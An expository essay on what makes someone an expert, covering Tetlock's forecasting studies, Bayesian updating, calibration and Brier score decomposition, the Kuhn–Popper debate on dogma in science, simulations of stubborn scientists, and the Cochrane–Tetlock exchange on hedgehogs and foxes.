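# What Makes Someone an Expert: Following the Evidence or Holding to a Doctrine

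## What expertise, dogma, updating and calibration mean

An expert is someone whose training, experience or track record gives other people reason to rely on their judgment in some field. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about which of these matters most. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who asked experts for predictions and then checked them. This research grew out of an argument about the Soviet Union.

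In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock attended a meeting of a US National Research Council committee on American–Soviet relations. As Tim Mack tells it, many participants made authoritative predictions about the Cold War that contradicted one another, and dismissed the opinions of equally qualified colleagues. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock said that liberals mostly feared the Reagan administration was escalating toward nuclear confrontation and driving the Soviet leadership back toward Stalinism. Conservatives saw the Soviet Union as a self-perpetuating totalitarian system that would not change. Mikhail Gorbachev then took power and began reforms far more radical than either side had expected, and within about six years the Soviet Union had collapsed. Hardly anyone admitted a mistake. Conservatives concluded that American pressure had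 forced the change, while liberals concluded that the Soviet economy was crumbling and reform would have come anyway.

Tim Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock wondered what "expert" meant if highly credentialed analysts could differ so much on such important matters. Tetlock responded by collecting predictions he could later check against events. Scholars still dispute what the modest accuracy he found implies.

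### Reputation and performance

The word "expert" has a social sense and a performance sense. In the social sense, an expert is someone whom others recognise as one, through degrees, posts, publications or fame. The Brains Blog's *Expertise and Society* explains that a person may be unable to get a terminal degree, publish in a journal or join a professional society if established experts do not judge them competent. It also uses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term "reputational experts" for people who hold the role or the credential without the competence.

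In the performance sense, an expert does or knows something better than other people. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise as knowledge of a specific domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance on tasks in that domain. They include performance because good reasoning can fail to match the facts. An astrologer, for example, can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars and human behaviour while making predictions that bear no relation to what happens. The performance must also be reproducible because most outcomes involve some luck, especially in small samples.

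A person can be an expert in one sense but not the other. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, gives the example of Andrew Wakefield, who had medical credentials and papers in prestigious journals but whose research linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent. Miranda Vilchis's opposite example is Alfred Wegener, a climate scientist whom geologists mocked for saying that the continents move. The Wakefield case is more convincing. Wegener was right about continental drift, but on Larrick and Feiler's definition, one success is not enough to tell an expert from someone who guessed well.

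Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares Tom Friedman, a famous *New York Times* columnist with access to the White House, with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska with no published work on world politics. Over four years, Flack put probabilities on hundreds of questions in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. He did well enough to be named a superforecaster, a person chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their field. Nobody knows whether Friedman forecasts better or worse than Flack, because Friedman writes that things "could" or "might" happen, and nobody can score that.

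The social sense of expertise is still indispensable. A patient in an emergency cannot test the surgeon and must rely on the white coat, as Miranda Vilchis concedes. Researchers need it too, because they usually have to recruit experts before anyone has measured their performance. A subject expert, then, is someone with recognised training or experience in the question's field. Whether subject experts also perform better has to be tested, and the answer depends on what they are compared with. A cardiologist may be much better than a layperson at predicting who will have a heart attack but still be less accurate than a simple formula.

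### Doctrine, dogmatism and three views of expertise

A doctrine is a settled body of theory and practice that members of a field are taught to work from. Larrick and Feiler note that a novice sees a problem about an inclined plane, whereas physics students learn to treat it as a case of conservation of momentum. Working from a doctrine saves a lot of effort, and nobody could practise medicine or engineering while re-deriving everything.

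Dogmatism means holding a belief so firmly that no realistic evidence would change it. Heather Battaly (2018), in *Closed-Mindedness and Dogmatism*, defines it by conduct, as an unwillingness to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to the beliefs one already holds. The two definitions usually apply to the same people, but not always. A scholar might read every rival theory with care and never change their mind, or might refuse to read a crank's latest manuscript but readily change their mind if a good experiment went against them. Battaly treats dogmatism as one kind of closed-mindedness, and she does not assume that closed-mindedness is always a vice.

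Someone can be highly confident without being dogmatic. A chemist may be almost certain that a perpetual motion machine will fail and still be able to describe a demonstration that would change her mind.

Three views of expertise differ in how much weight they give to doctrine, belief revision and past success. On the first, an expert has mastered the doctrine of a field and applies it faithfully, and a readiness to drop it at each surprise would be a sign of poor training. On the second, an expert revises beliefs as evidence arrives. Khorasanee's *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness* divides that process into three stages: not screening out new claims, weighing their evidential strength impartially, and updating beliefs accordingly. On the third, an expert is someone who has succeeded repeatedly in a learnable environment, where stable cues and prompt, clear feedback allow practice to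 build skill. Chess offers such an environment, but predicting the fall of governments decades ahead probably does not, since a forecaster may retire before learning the result.

Tetlock's terms mostly concern the conflict between holding to a doctrine and revising one's views. *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* takes two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog is an expert who reasons from one big idea, and a fox is an expert who combines many ideas and qualifies their conclusions. Neither definition includes accuracy, so we need data to determine whether foxes are more accurate.

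### How far evidence should move a belief

Updating means changing the probability one gives to a claim because of new evidence. The standard for how far to move is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory. Its most convenient form uses odds, the ratio of the probability of one hypothesis to that of its rival:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains that the likelihood of a hypothesis is the degree to which it predicts the data. The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by how well they predict the data.

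Suppose an expert gives theory A a probability of 80% and its only rival, theory B, 20%. Her odds on A are 0.8/0.2, or 4. A certain event has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. The event does not happen. The probability of its not happening was 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Her new odds on A are 4 × (0.1/0.7), or about 0.57. To convert the odds to a probability, she divides them by one plus the odds. The result is 0.57/1.57, or about 36%, so she should now think A less likely than B.

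If the event had occurred, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.3, or 3, raising the odds to 12 and her confidence in A to about 92%. That is a rise of 12 points, compared with a drop of 44 after the failure, because she expected the event to occur. Someone who stays at 75% after the failure has updated too little, and someone who drops to 5% has updated too much. Tetlock describes both errors in his conversation with Labenz, saying that people are sometimes too slow to change their minds and sometimes too jumpy.

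The rule also distinguishes confidence from dogmatism. If the expert starts at 99% and a series of independent predictions fail, each with the same probabilities as before, her confidence falls to about 93% after the first failure, 67% after the second and 22% after the third. She needed three failures to change sides, which is appropriate for someone who began nearly certain. An expert who starts at exactly 100% never moves, because no finite likelihood ratio can bring infinite odds down.

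Few people claim literal certainty. A more common way to avoid updating is to revise, after the fact, what the theory predicted. If the expert decides that A had really given the event only a 0.5 chance, the non-event has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.7, and her confidence falls from 80% to 74% instead of to 36%. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences of this kind: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. It adds that a phrase such as "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, so a forecaster who used it never gave the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Both defences can be legitimate. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gave a fairly high probability to a fatal clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea by some date.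 No clash occurs, but the two powers keep risking one, and the forecaster may be right to say that it was close. An outsider, though, cannot easily tell whether such a defence is honest. Writing the probabilities down beforehand at least prevents the expert from changing the theory's predictions later.

Bayes' rule also helps explain the Cold War dispute. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as central. If the liberal and conservative theories both gave radical reform a probability of about 5%, the likelihood ratio between them was 1, and Gorbachev's reforms gave neither camp a reason to move toward the other. Both theories should have become less credible relative to a third account that made reform more likely. An analyst who considered only the first two could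 see both fail and still find no reason to switch.

Part of that quarrel concerned conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a stated event or policy comes first. An example is "If Washington keeps up the pressure, Moscow will retrench." These are the forecasts policy-makers most want, but they are hard to check because nobody can see what Moscow would have done under a gentler policy.

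### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Bayes' rule applies to a single belief as evidence comes in, but judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. One of the two properties that matter is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% probability, about 70% occur. Most people fall short of this. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions in which people are 90% confident typically turn out right just 70% of the time. When the forecast is a range instead of a probability, the corresponding fault is overprecision, which means giving ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than stated. Someone who gives ten "90% ranges" for quantities such as next year's oil price and inflation rate should expect about one miss, and someone with five misses is probably overprecise.

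Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describe it as how well a forecaster separates occurrences from non-occurrences. They measured both properties in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score.)

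Suppose two forecasters predict the chance of rain for ten days, and it rains on three of them. The first says 30% every day. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7², or 0.49, on each rainy day and 0.3², or 0.09, on each dry day, so the average is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on exactly 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The second forecaster says 90% on the three rainy days and 10% on the rest. Every gap is 0.1, so the score is 0.01. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, because it rained on all of the 90% days and none of the 10% days.

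The Brier score splits into three parts that show where such differences come from:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

To compute them, one first groups the forecasts by the probability stated.

- Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often events happened in each group and b, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts.
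- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the events in it happened, weighted in the same way.

| Forecaster | Base-rate uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on rainy days, 10% on dry days | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% on rainy days, 90% on dry days | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

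The third row shows a forecaster who gets everything backwards. The discrimination term is as high as it can be, because it measures only whether the two kinds of day received different forecasts. The whole penalty comes from miscalibration. A client who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and get very accurate ones.

This split goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, and *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) describes it as a standard method in forecast verification. Murphy called calibration "reliability", and many writers call discrimination "resolution". *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that the uncertainty term equals the score of a judge who states the base rate every time. This term depends on the events and not on the forecaster,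 so comparing raw scores can be misleading. Tetlock and Mellers give the example that a good score is much easier to get in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St. Louis, where it varies a lot. If it rains on 3% of days, a forecaster who says 3% every morning scores about 0.03 without knowing any meteorology. Tetlock and Mellers also note that the score treats over- and underprediction as equally bad, so an analyst whose only error was to miss World War III could still rank first.

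So calibration alone is not expertise. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative. Anyone with an almanac can be as well calibrated as the forecaster who says 30% every day, but predicting which days will be wet takes some knowledge of the weather.

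## Expertise as commitment to an established doctrine

A forecaster usually learns to predict which days will be wet from a doctrine that other people developed. Some historians and philosophers of science go further and argue that experts should hold to their field's doctrine even when some of the evidence goes against it, because a field whose members keep debating the basics never gets far enough to learn anything difficult.

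### Kuhn on the function of dogma

The best-known version of this argument comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes how Aristotle's scientific writings bewildered Kuhn until, rather suddenly, they made sense on their own terms. In 1959 he told a University of Utah conference on scientific talent that science rests on a "dogmatic initiation" into an existing tradition. Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, suggests that this startled the audience, since the usual view was that creative scientists clear their minds of prejudice. In 1961 he read a paper at Oxford called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", and the next year he published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which sold a million copies in his lifetime.

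Kuhn's argument begins with training. Science students learn mostly from textbooks, solving problems much like those the book has already worked through, and they seldom attempt their own research before the doctorate. In *Normal Science*, Schindler quotes Kuhn's remark in the Oxford paper that students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they are joining. Kuhn called what they absorb a paradigm, meaning a model achievement, such as Newton's account of the planets, along with the theory, instruments and standards that go with it. A paradigm is roughly a doctrine plus a set of worked examples. Someone who has learned one knows which problems are worth attempting and what a solution would look like.

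Trained scientists spend nearly all their time on what Kuhn called normal science: measuring the constants in a theory's equations, improving instruments, and extending the theory to new cases. He compared this to solving puzzles. People will spend hours on a jigsaw because they trust that the pieces fit together, and they don't trim the edges when two pieces don't join. For about sixty years after Newton published his theory, scientists had trouble reconciling it with the Moon's orbit, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation. The problem was solved in 1750 without changing the law. Kuhn thought that when a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues normally blame the scientist and not the theory, and that they are right to, quoting the proverb about the poor carpenter who blames his tools.

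Kuhn also thought that only committed people would take on work this detailed. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, doubts this. A scientist might solve puzzles to earn a living, or to build a reputation that will later get more radical ideas heard. Scientists also don't have to believe a theory to work out its consequences, just as a logician can derive a conclusion from premises she thinks false. Rowbottom does accept the weaker point that if no part of a theory were off limits, scientists would spend their careers arguing about fundamentals.

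In Kuhn's account, commitment to a theory is also a cause of scientific change. A result is an anomaly only if it violates a definite expectation. Mercury's orbit, for example, turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers could notice such a small gap only after using Newton's theory to calculate in detail how much the other planets pull on Mercury. With a looser theory, or less commitment to it, they would have had no prediction for the observation to contradict. Kuhn concluded that scientists eventually learn through normal science where the serious faults in their theory lie, and that this is the time for them to become critics.

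The weak point is the word "eventually". Rowbottom complains that Kuhn never explains what makes an anomaly severe, who decides, or how long to persist. People can also get used to an anomaly. Kuhn wrote that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was a scandal by the time Copernicus replaced it. Milavec (1993), in *If I Join Forces With Mr. Kuhn*, argues instead that astronomers had long accepted the system's errors as inevitable, and that Copernicus was different because they still bothered him. If so, firm expectations made the errors visible but did not make anyone act on them.

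### Polanyi on apprenticeship

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, gave the official comment on Kuhn's Oxford paper. He said he had tried in vain for years to draw attention to how much research depends on commitment to established beliefs, and he offered to "join forces with Mr. Kuhn". Jacobs, in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn*, thinks Kuhn had already borrowed a good deal from Polanyi without saying so.

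Polanyi argued for deferring to a tradition because experts have tacit knowledge, meaning they know more than they can put into words. An apprentice learns it by watching and copying a master, often before understanding why, and so has to accept the master's authority for a time. Someone who demanded a justification for each step would never acquire the skill, because the master could not supply one. In an example Kuhn gave later, a physicist reading an ammeter sees the state of a whole circuit where a layperson sees a needle resting on a number, and the physicist could not easily stop seeing it that way.

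Polanyi also thought scientists were right to set some anomalies aside, expecting either to explain them later or to find that they were illusions. But according to Jacobs, he counted science among self-confirming systems of belief, along with Marxism, psychoanalysis and Zande witchcraft. Each has its own vocabulary, which limits the questions its followers can ask, and the answers tend to support the system. A long apprenticeship and sincere commitment are therefore not enough to make someone an expert in the performance sense, since a witch doctor may have both. Polanyi's argument explains why a person who wants to learn chemistry should submit to chemists, but it gives an outsider no way to tell which masters are worth submitting to.

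### Lakatos on what to protect

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, tried to say which beliefs scientists should protect and for how long. His essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume that grew out of a 1965 conference in London, divided a research programme into a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core is the few assumptions that adherents agree to keep, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The protective belt is the auxiliary assumptions needed to derive predictions from the core, such as the number and masses of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, adherents change the auxiliary assumptions and keep the core.

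When a prediction fails, scientists can consistently keep the theory and blame an auxiliary assumption, as Lakatos recommended, because the failure shows only that something in the whole set of assumptions is false. Bayes' rule can also support this choice. In one example, a theory has a probability of 90% and an independent auxiliary assumption has a probability of 60%. If both are true, the prediction cannot fail, and if either is false, it fails half the time. The chance of failure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4. One failure lowers the odds on the theory from 9:1 to 3.6:1, which lowers its probability from 90% to 78%. The same failure lowers the auxiliary assumption's probability much more, from 60% to 13%.

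Each failed prediction still makes the theory less probable. If scientists bring in a new auxiliary hypothesis, also 60% likely to be true, and the prediction fails again, the theory's probability drops to 59%, and after a third such failure to 37%. Someone who has replaced the auxiliary three times and is still 90% sure of the theory is not counting the failures against it.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes predicted unexpected facts and some of those predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only patched up known failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the calculated position. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it does not exist. They could explain the orbit only after Einstein replaced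 Newton's laws, the programme's hard core. An astronomer of the 1860s still had good reason to search for Vulcan. Lakatos set no time limit after which such a search would become unreasonable, so his test is more useful for judging past programmes than for deciding when an expert should give one up.

### Popper's reply

Karl Popper, the philosopher Kuhn was mainly arguing against, held that scientists should try as hard as they can to overthrow their own theories. The two men met at the London conference. *Normal Science and Dogmatism, Paradigms and Progress* (2009) reports that Kuhn called their differences "comparatively secondary" and then said that a field becomes a science precisely when its members abandon critical discourse.

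Popper began his answer, "Normal Science and its Dangers", by conceding that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it before reading Kuhn. But he disliked it, and called the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", a victim of bad teaching who had learned a technique without asking why it worked. He remembered the physicist Philipp Frank complaining, around 1933, about engineering students who wanted only the facts they could apply with a good conscience and felt uneasy about any theory still in dispute. Popper thought that if that attitude became normal, it would endanger science and even civilisation.

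He also disputed the history, arguing that few of the scientists whom historians remember fit Kuhn's description. Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary when he sailed on the *Beagle*, yet his account of the voyage is full of fundamental problems and competing guesses about how to solve them. A science also does not always have one ruling doctrine. At least three theories of matter had competed since antiquity, and their supporters had argued fruitfully the whole time.

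Popper's main objection was to Kuhn's suggestion that people can argue rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals, an assumption he thought lay behind Kuhn's whole position. On this view, a paradigm's users cannot properly criticise it from outside. Popper called this the Myth of the Framework. He granted that we always think inside some framework, but said that we can break out of it whenever we try, into one that is "better and roomier". Many Hopi speakers have learned English, although the two languages are very different. Physicists can likewise compare Newton with Einstein and show that Newton's theory is an excellent approximation to Einstein's in most cases.

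On this point later evidence mostly favours Popper. In the same volume the philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed that many physicists had lived through the change from Newton to Einstein and could later give their reasons for switching. Nye reports that historians of chemistry who looked closely at supposed revolutions have found small, gradual changes, with old practices continuing beside new ones. The case for holding firm can survive this evidence, because it depends only on the claim that detailed work requires people to take a good deal for granted, and they can do so while still being able to question it.

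Popper came close to saying so in the same essay, where he wrote that he had always stressed the need for "some dogmatism", because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. Rowbottom points out that this differs from Kuhn's dogma. A scientist can follow the rule "don't blame the theory too quickly" without being dogmatically attached to the theory.

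The historian L. Pearce Williams, writing in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, thought that neither Thomas Kuhn nor Karl Popper had enough evidence, because nobody had surveyed what scientists actually do. Michael Faraday's published papers on electricity in the 1830s look like typical puzzle solving, but his diary and letters show him testing fundamental ideas about matter and force from 1821 on. Spectroscopists, by contrast, spent the years from 1870 to 1900 mapping the spectra of the elements with ever greater precision and hardly tried to refute anything.

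### Was it dogma at all?

Schindler argues that Kuhn's critics, and many of his admirers, have misread him. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* never describes normal science as dogmatic. Kuhn seems to have regretted using the word in 1961. He refused to let anyone reprint the Oxford paper, and he agreed to come to London only if the organisers took "Dogma" out of the title of his session.

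In Schindler's account, scientists stick with a paradigm for good reasons. They adopted it because it solved problems that its rivals could not. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity, for instance, accounted for nearly all the effects known at the time, while each competing theory accounted for only some. Each later success gives scientists more reason to expect further successes from the paradigm. They tolerate anomalies because every theory has some, and rejecting theories for that reason would leave them with none. Kuhn compared changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which is wasteful unless circumstances require it.

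Schindler adds that scientists do not behave like dogmatists. People who did not care whether the evidence agreed with them would be unlikely to search for it as long as scientists have. Copernicus's system implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers kept looking for the shift and finally observed it in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus published. Physicists searched for decades for the Higgs boson, a particle that their theory of matter required, before detecting it in 2012.

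Most of this is persuasive, since a scientist who will change paradigms once failures accumulate is not a dogmatist. But some of Kuhn's remarks are harder to reconcile with the milder reading. He wrote that lifelong resistance to a new theory, especially from people who built their careers on the old one, "is not a violation of scientific standards". He also called normal scientists "often intolerant" of other people's new theories, which Schindler explains as a reasonable response to far-fetched proposals.

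A larger difficulty is that Schindler's scientists are justified in holding on as long as no better alternative is available, but whether one is available depends partly on whether anyone has been looking. If all the experts in a field hold firm for good reasons, they may remain justified indefinitely because none of them has spent ten years developing a rival.

### A field with both critics and defenders

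Rowbottom's solution is to ask what a field needs as a whole instead of how each scientist should behave. Popper wanted every scientist to be a critic, while Kuhn wanted nearly all of them to be puzzle solvers until a crisis, when they would all question the basics together. Neither seriously considered having some scientists criticize while others solved puzzles.

Rowbottom argues that science needs people to propose new theories, apply accepted ones to puzzles, and criticize theories, which involves attacking them, defending them and judging the result. He imagines two dogmatists, each devoted to a theory that contradicts the other's and unwilling ever to give it up. Each looks for every possible excuse for his own theory and every possible fault in his rival's. Together they examine both theories more thoroughly than two fair-minded people would, because a fair-minded person would have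 dropped one of the theories at an early setback. Both theories are therefore criticized even though neither man accepts criticism of his own.

This works only if someone else does the judging. In a field made up entirely of dogmatists, the argument would never end. The judge could be a third scientist who is dogmatic about something else, as long as he has no stake in this dispute. Rowbottom also thinks people differ in temperament, and that someone good at attacking theories may be a poor puzzle solver because the work bores him.

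The proposal justifies stubborn experts by what they contribute to their field, but it does not make their opinions reliable. A patient choosing a treatment or a minister choosing a policy gains nothing if a specialist's stubbornness will help the profession reach the truth in twenty years. Outsiders who want to know how likely a claim is to be true should ask one of the judges. Rowbottom also leaves open how many defenders, attackers and judges a field should have, which he calls the crucial question.

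### Simulated scientists

Philosophers have tried to answer that question with computer simulations, usually based on a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two arms that pay out at different rates. A player can find out how good an arm is only by pulling it. The arms stand for two methods, such as an established treatment and a new one. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a version in which method A succeeds half the time and method B slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε.

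The simulated scientists in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) do not know that method B is better than method A. Each has a credence, a number between 0 and 1, that B is better. In each round, those who favour B use it, and those who favour A use A. They then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. The process repeats until the group settles down, usually in agreement. Sometimes they agree on A, and the mistake is permanent because nobody is still using B and producing evidence about it.

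An example shows how one stubborn person can prevent this. Suppose A is known to succeed 50% of the time, and B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three scientists start with credences of 60%, 80% and 90% that B is better, and they are right. In the first round they see a total of ten trials of B, and by bad luck only three succeed. There are four more failures than successes, so everyone's odds that B is better fall by a factor of about 5 (1.5⁴).

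| Scientist | Starting credence in B | After 3 successes in 10 trials | After 6 successes in 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 60% | 23% | 40% |
| Middle | 80% | 44% | 64% |
| Most confident | 90% | 64% | 80% |

The first two now prefer A and stop using B, and the inquiry would end there without the third scientist. She continues with B, gets the expected six successes in ten, and shares the results. The middle scientist returns to B at once, and another average round would bring the least confident one back to 60%. All three followed Bayes' rule exactly. The group recovered because one of them had started out more confident than the evidence at the time may have warranted.

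The same confidence is a disadvantage when B is the worse method. Someone who starts at 90% would then need three average rounds to give it up, and someone who starts at 99.9% would need nine.

Kevin Zollman studied this trade-off in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using a somewhat richer model of belief. He found that a group does best if its members disagree long enough to give each method a fair trial and then stop disagreeing. This can happen if scientists begin with extreme opinions, like the third scientist in the example, or if they hear from only a few colleagues, so that an unlucky result does not reach everybody at once. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns against combining the two, because together they make the disagreement "too stable" and leave the group worse off than either would alone. Stubbornness is therefore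 more likely to do harm in a field whose members already talk little to one another.

Later simulations varied the source of the stubbornness. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor simulated scientists who tended to ignore results that seemed improbable given their existing beliefs. A moderate bias often helped the group, for the same reason that extreme starting opinions do, but a strong one hurt it. When the scientists in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* preferred to act as their neighbours did, the group generally became worse at reaching an accurate consensus. Both kinds of scientist may look dogmatic, but the conformist abandons a promising minority method because it is unpopular, which is when the group most needs someone to continue with it. Popper had made a similar complaint about normal scientists who accept a new theory only once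 it is fashionable.

These results depend heavily on the model's inputs. In the example, a first round bad enough to discourage the middle scientist happens about 5% of the time with ten trials, about 1% with a hundred, and practically never with a thousand. A field that can run large, decisive studies therefore has little use for stubborn members, while a field with small samples and slight differences between methods may need several. A real community seldom knows which situation it is in, so it cannot use the model to decide how stubborn its members should be. Across many versions of the model, groups do better if they keep pursuing more than one option for a while, but the simulations do not show that dogmatism is the best way to achieve this. A funding agency could get the same benefit by paying a few open-minded people to continue with the unpopular method.

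### Hedgehogs and the effects of policy

The arguments so far defend commitment as good for a field. The economist John Cochrane has argued that it improves an individual expert's judgment. In 2011 Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote the lead essay for a debate on Cato Unbound, a site run by the libertarian Cato Institute. They reported that hedgehogs had made worse predictions than foxes in Tetlock's study of political experts. Cochrane replied in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* that Tetlock had asked the wrong kind of question.

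Cochrane agreed that economists are bad at forecasting, and said that their own theories predict this. If people knew that the stock market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, pushing the price up until the opportunity was gone. If depositors knew that a bank run was coming tomorrow, they would withdraw their money today. So failing to foresee such events is not evidence that economists misunderstand them.

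Economists mostly study what a policy would do, Cochrane went on, such as how much more people would produce after a stimulus or how much less they would work after a tax rise. Such conditional forecasts require knowledge of causes, which a good record of ordinary prediction does not guarantee. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict recessions, but a government could not prevent one by forcing the gap to change. Cochrane compared this to making a weather forecaster lie in order to get a sunny weekend.

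Cochrane thinks the hedgehog's approach is right for questions about causes. He argues that people get lost in the details of policy debates, and that those who mix economics with sociology, psychology and Marxism end up "hopelessly muddled". An economist who sticks to supply and demand and a few other principles at least gets the direction of an effect right, though Cochrane admits that its size is much harder to predict. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down and would lead to stagflation, in which inflation and unemployment are both high. Friedman made this correct prediction from one simple theory and ignored the large computer models of the day. He also declined to issue quarterly inflation forecasts.

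Friedman's success is striking, but Cochrane chose it afterwards and did not count the hedgehogs who applied a simple theory with equal conviction and were wrong. Robin Hanson, another economist in the debate, asked for that count in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs*. He wrote that researchers can score conditional forecasts by waiting to see which conditions come true and grading only the forecasts that depended on them. Since many forecasts would drop out, the study would have to be even bigger than Tetlock's. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for it. He expected prestigious academics to want a high price for taking part in public, since Tetlock had needed to promise his experts anonymity. He also found it "a bit suspicious" that Cochrane had shown no interest in designing a better test.

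Gardner and Tetlock were more sympathetic to the hypothesis but thought it harder to test than Hanson did. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, they wrote that governments rarely adopt a policy exactly as a forecaster imagined it. When a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result does not follow, the forecaster can always say that the forecast's condition was never met, as experts in Tetlock's study had done.

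Cochrane's own example about interest rates illustrates another problem with Hanson's scoring method, which is that governments don't adopt policies at random. If a stimulus adds one percentage point to growth, but governments try it only when the economy is about to shrink by 3%, growth after a stimulus will average −2%. A forecaster who knows nothing about causes, but has noticed that stimulus packages come with recessions, can predict −2% growth if there is a stimulus and get an excellent score. That score doesn't measure whether an economist is right that the stimulus adds a point. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare similar economies with and without the policy, ideally ones where chance decided which got it.

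Gardner and Tetlock also gave two reasons for expecting Cochrane to be wrong. First, experts are no better at predicting changes of policy or regime, the usual "if" part of a conditional forecast, than at predicting the economic and political results. Second, people misjudge combinations of events. They may think a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, even though the second includes the first. Neither reason fully answers Cochrane's claim. An economist can know what a tariff would do to prices without knowing whether Congress will pass one or estimating the chance that both things happen. The dam example does suggest that a vivid causal story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, and hedgehogs favor causal stories.

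Gardner and Tetlock found a different defence of hedgehogs more plausible. Hedgehogs make bold forecasts, so when something astonishing happens, one of them has usually predicted it. But they also raise many false alarms. Gardner and Tetlock wrote that whether the occasional hit justifies the false alarms is a value judgment. A government worried about a surprise attack might accept twenty false warnings to get one true one, provided it had the resources to respond to all twenty-one.

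## Expertise as revising beliefs in step with the evidence

A government that cannot respond to all twenty-one warnings needs to know how likely each one is to be true, and those probabilities change as news comes in. Some people think someone is an expert because she keeps such probabilities up to date. She has probably learned a doctrine too, but on this view others should consult her because her confidence follows the evidence.

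### The cost of not updating

Suppose the evidence supports a probability q for some claim, and an expert states r. With probability q the claim turns out true and her Brier score is (1 − r)². Otherwise it is r². Her expected score is therefore

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

Multiplying out the left side gives q − 2qr + r², and adding and subtracting q² gives the right side. The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that nobody with the same evidence can avoid. The term (r − q)² is the extra penalty for stating a value other than q, and it is zero only when r equals q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call this extra penalty a divergence. They credit Brier as the first to seek a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

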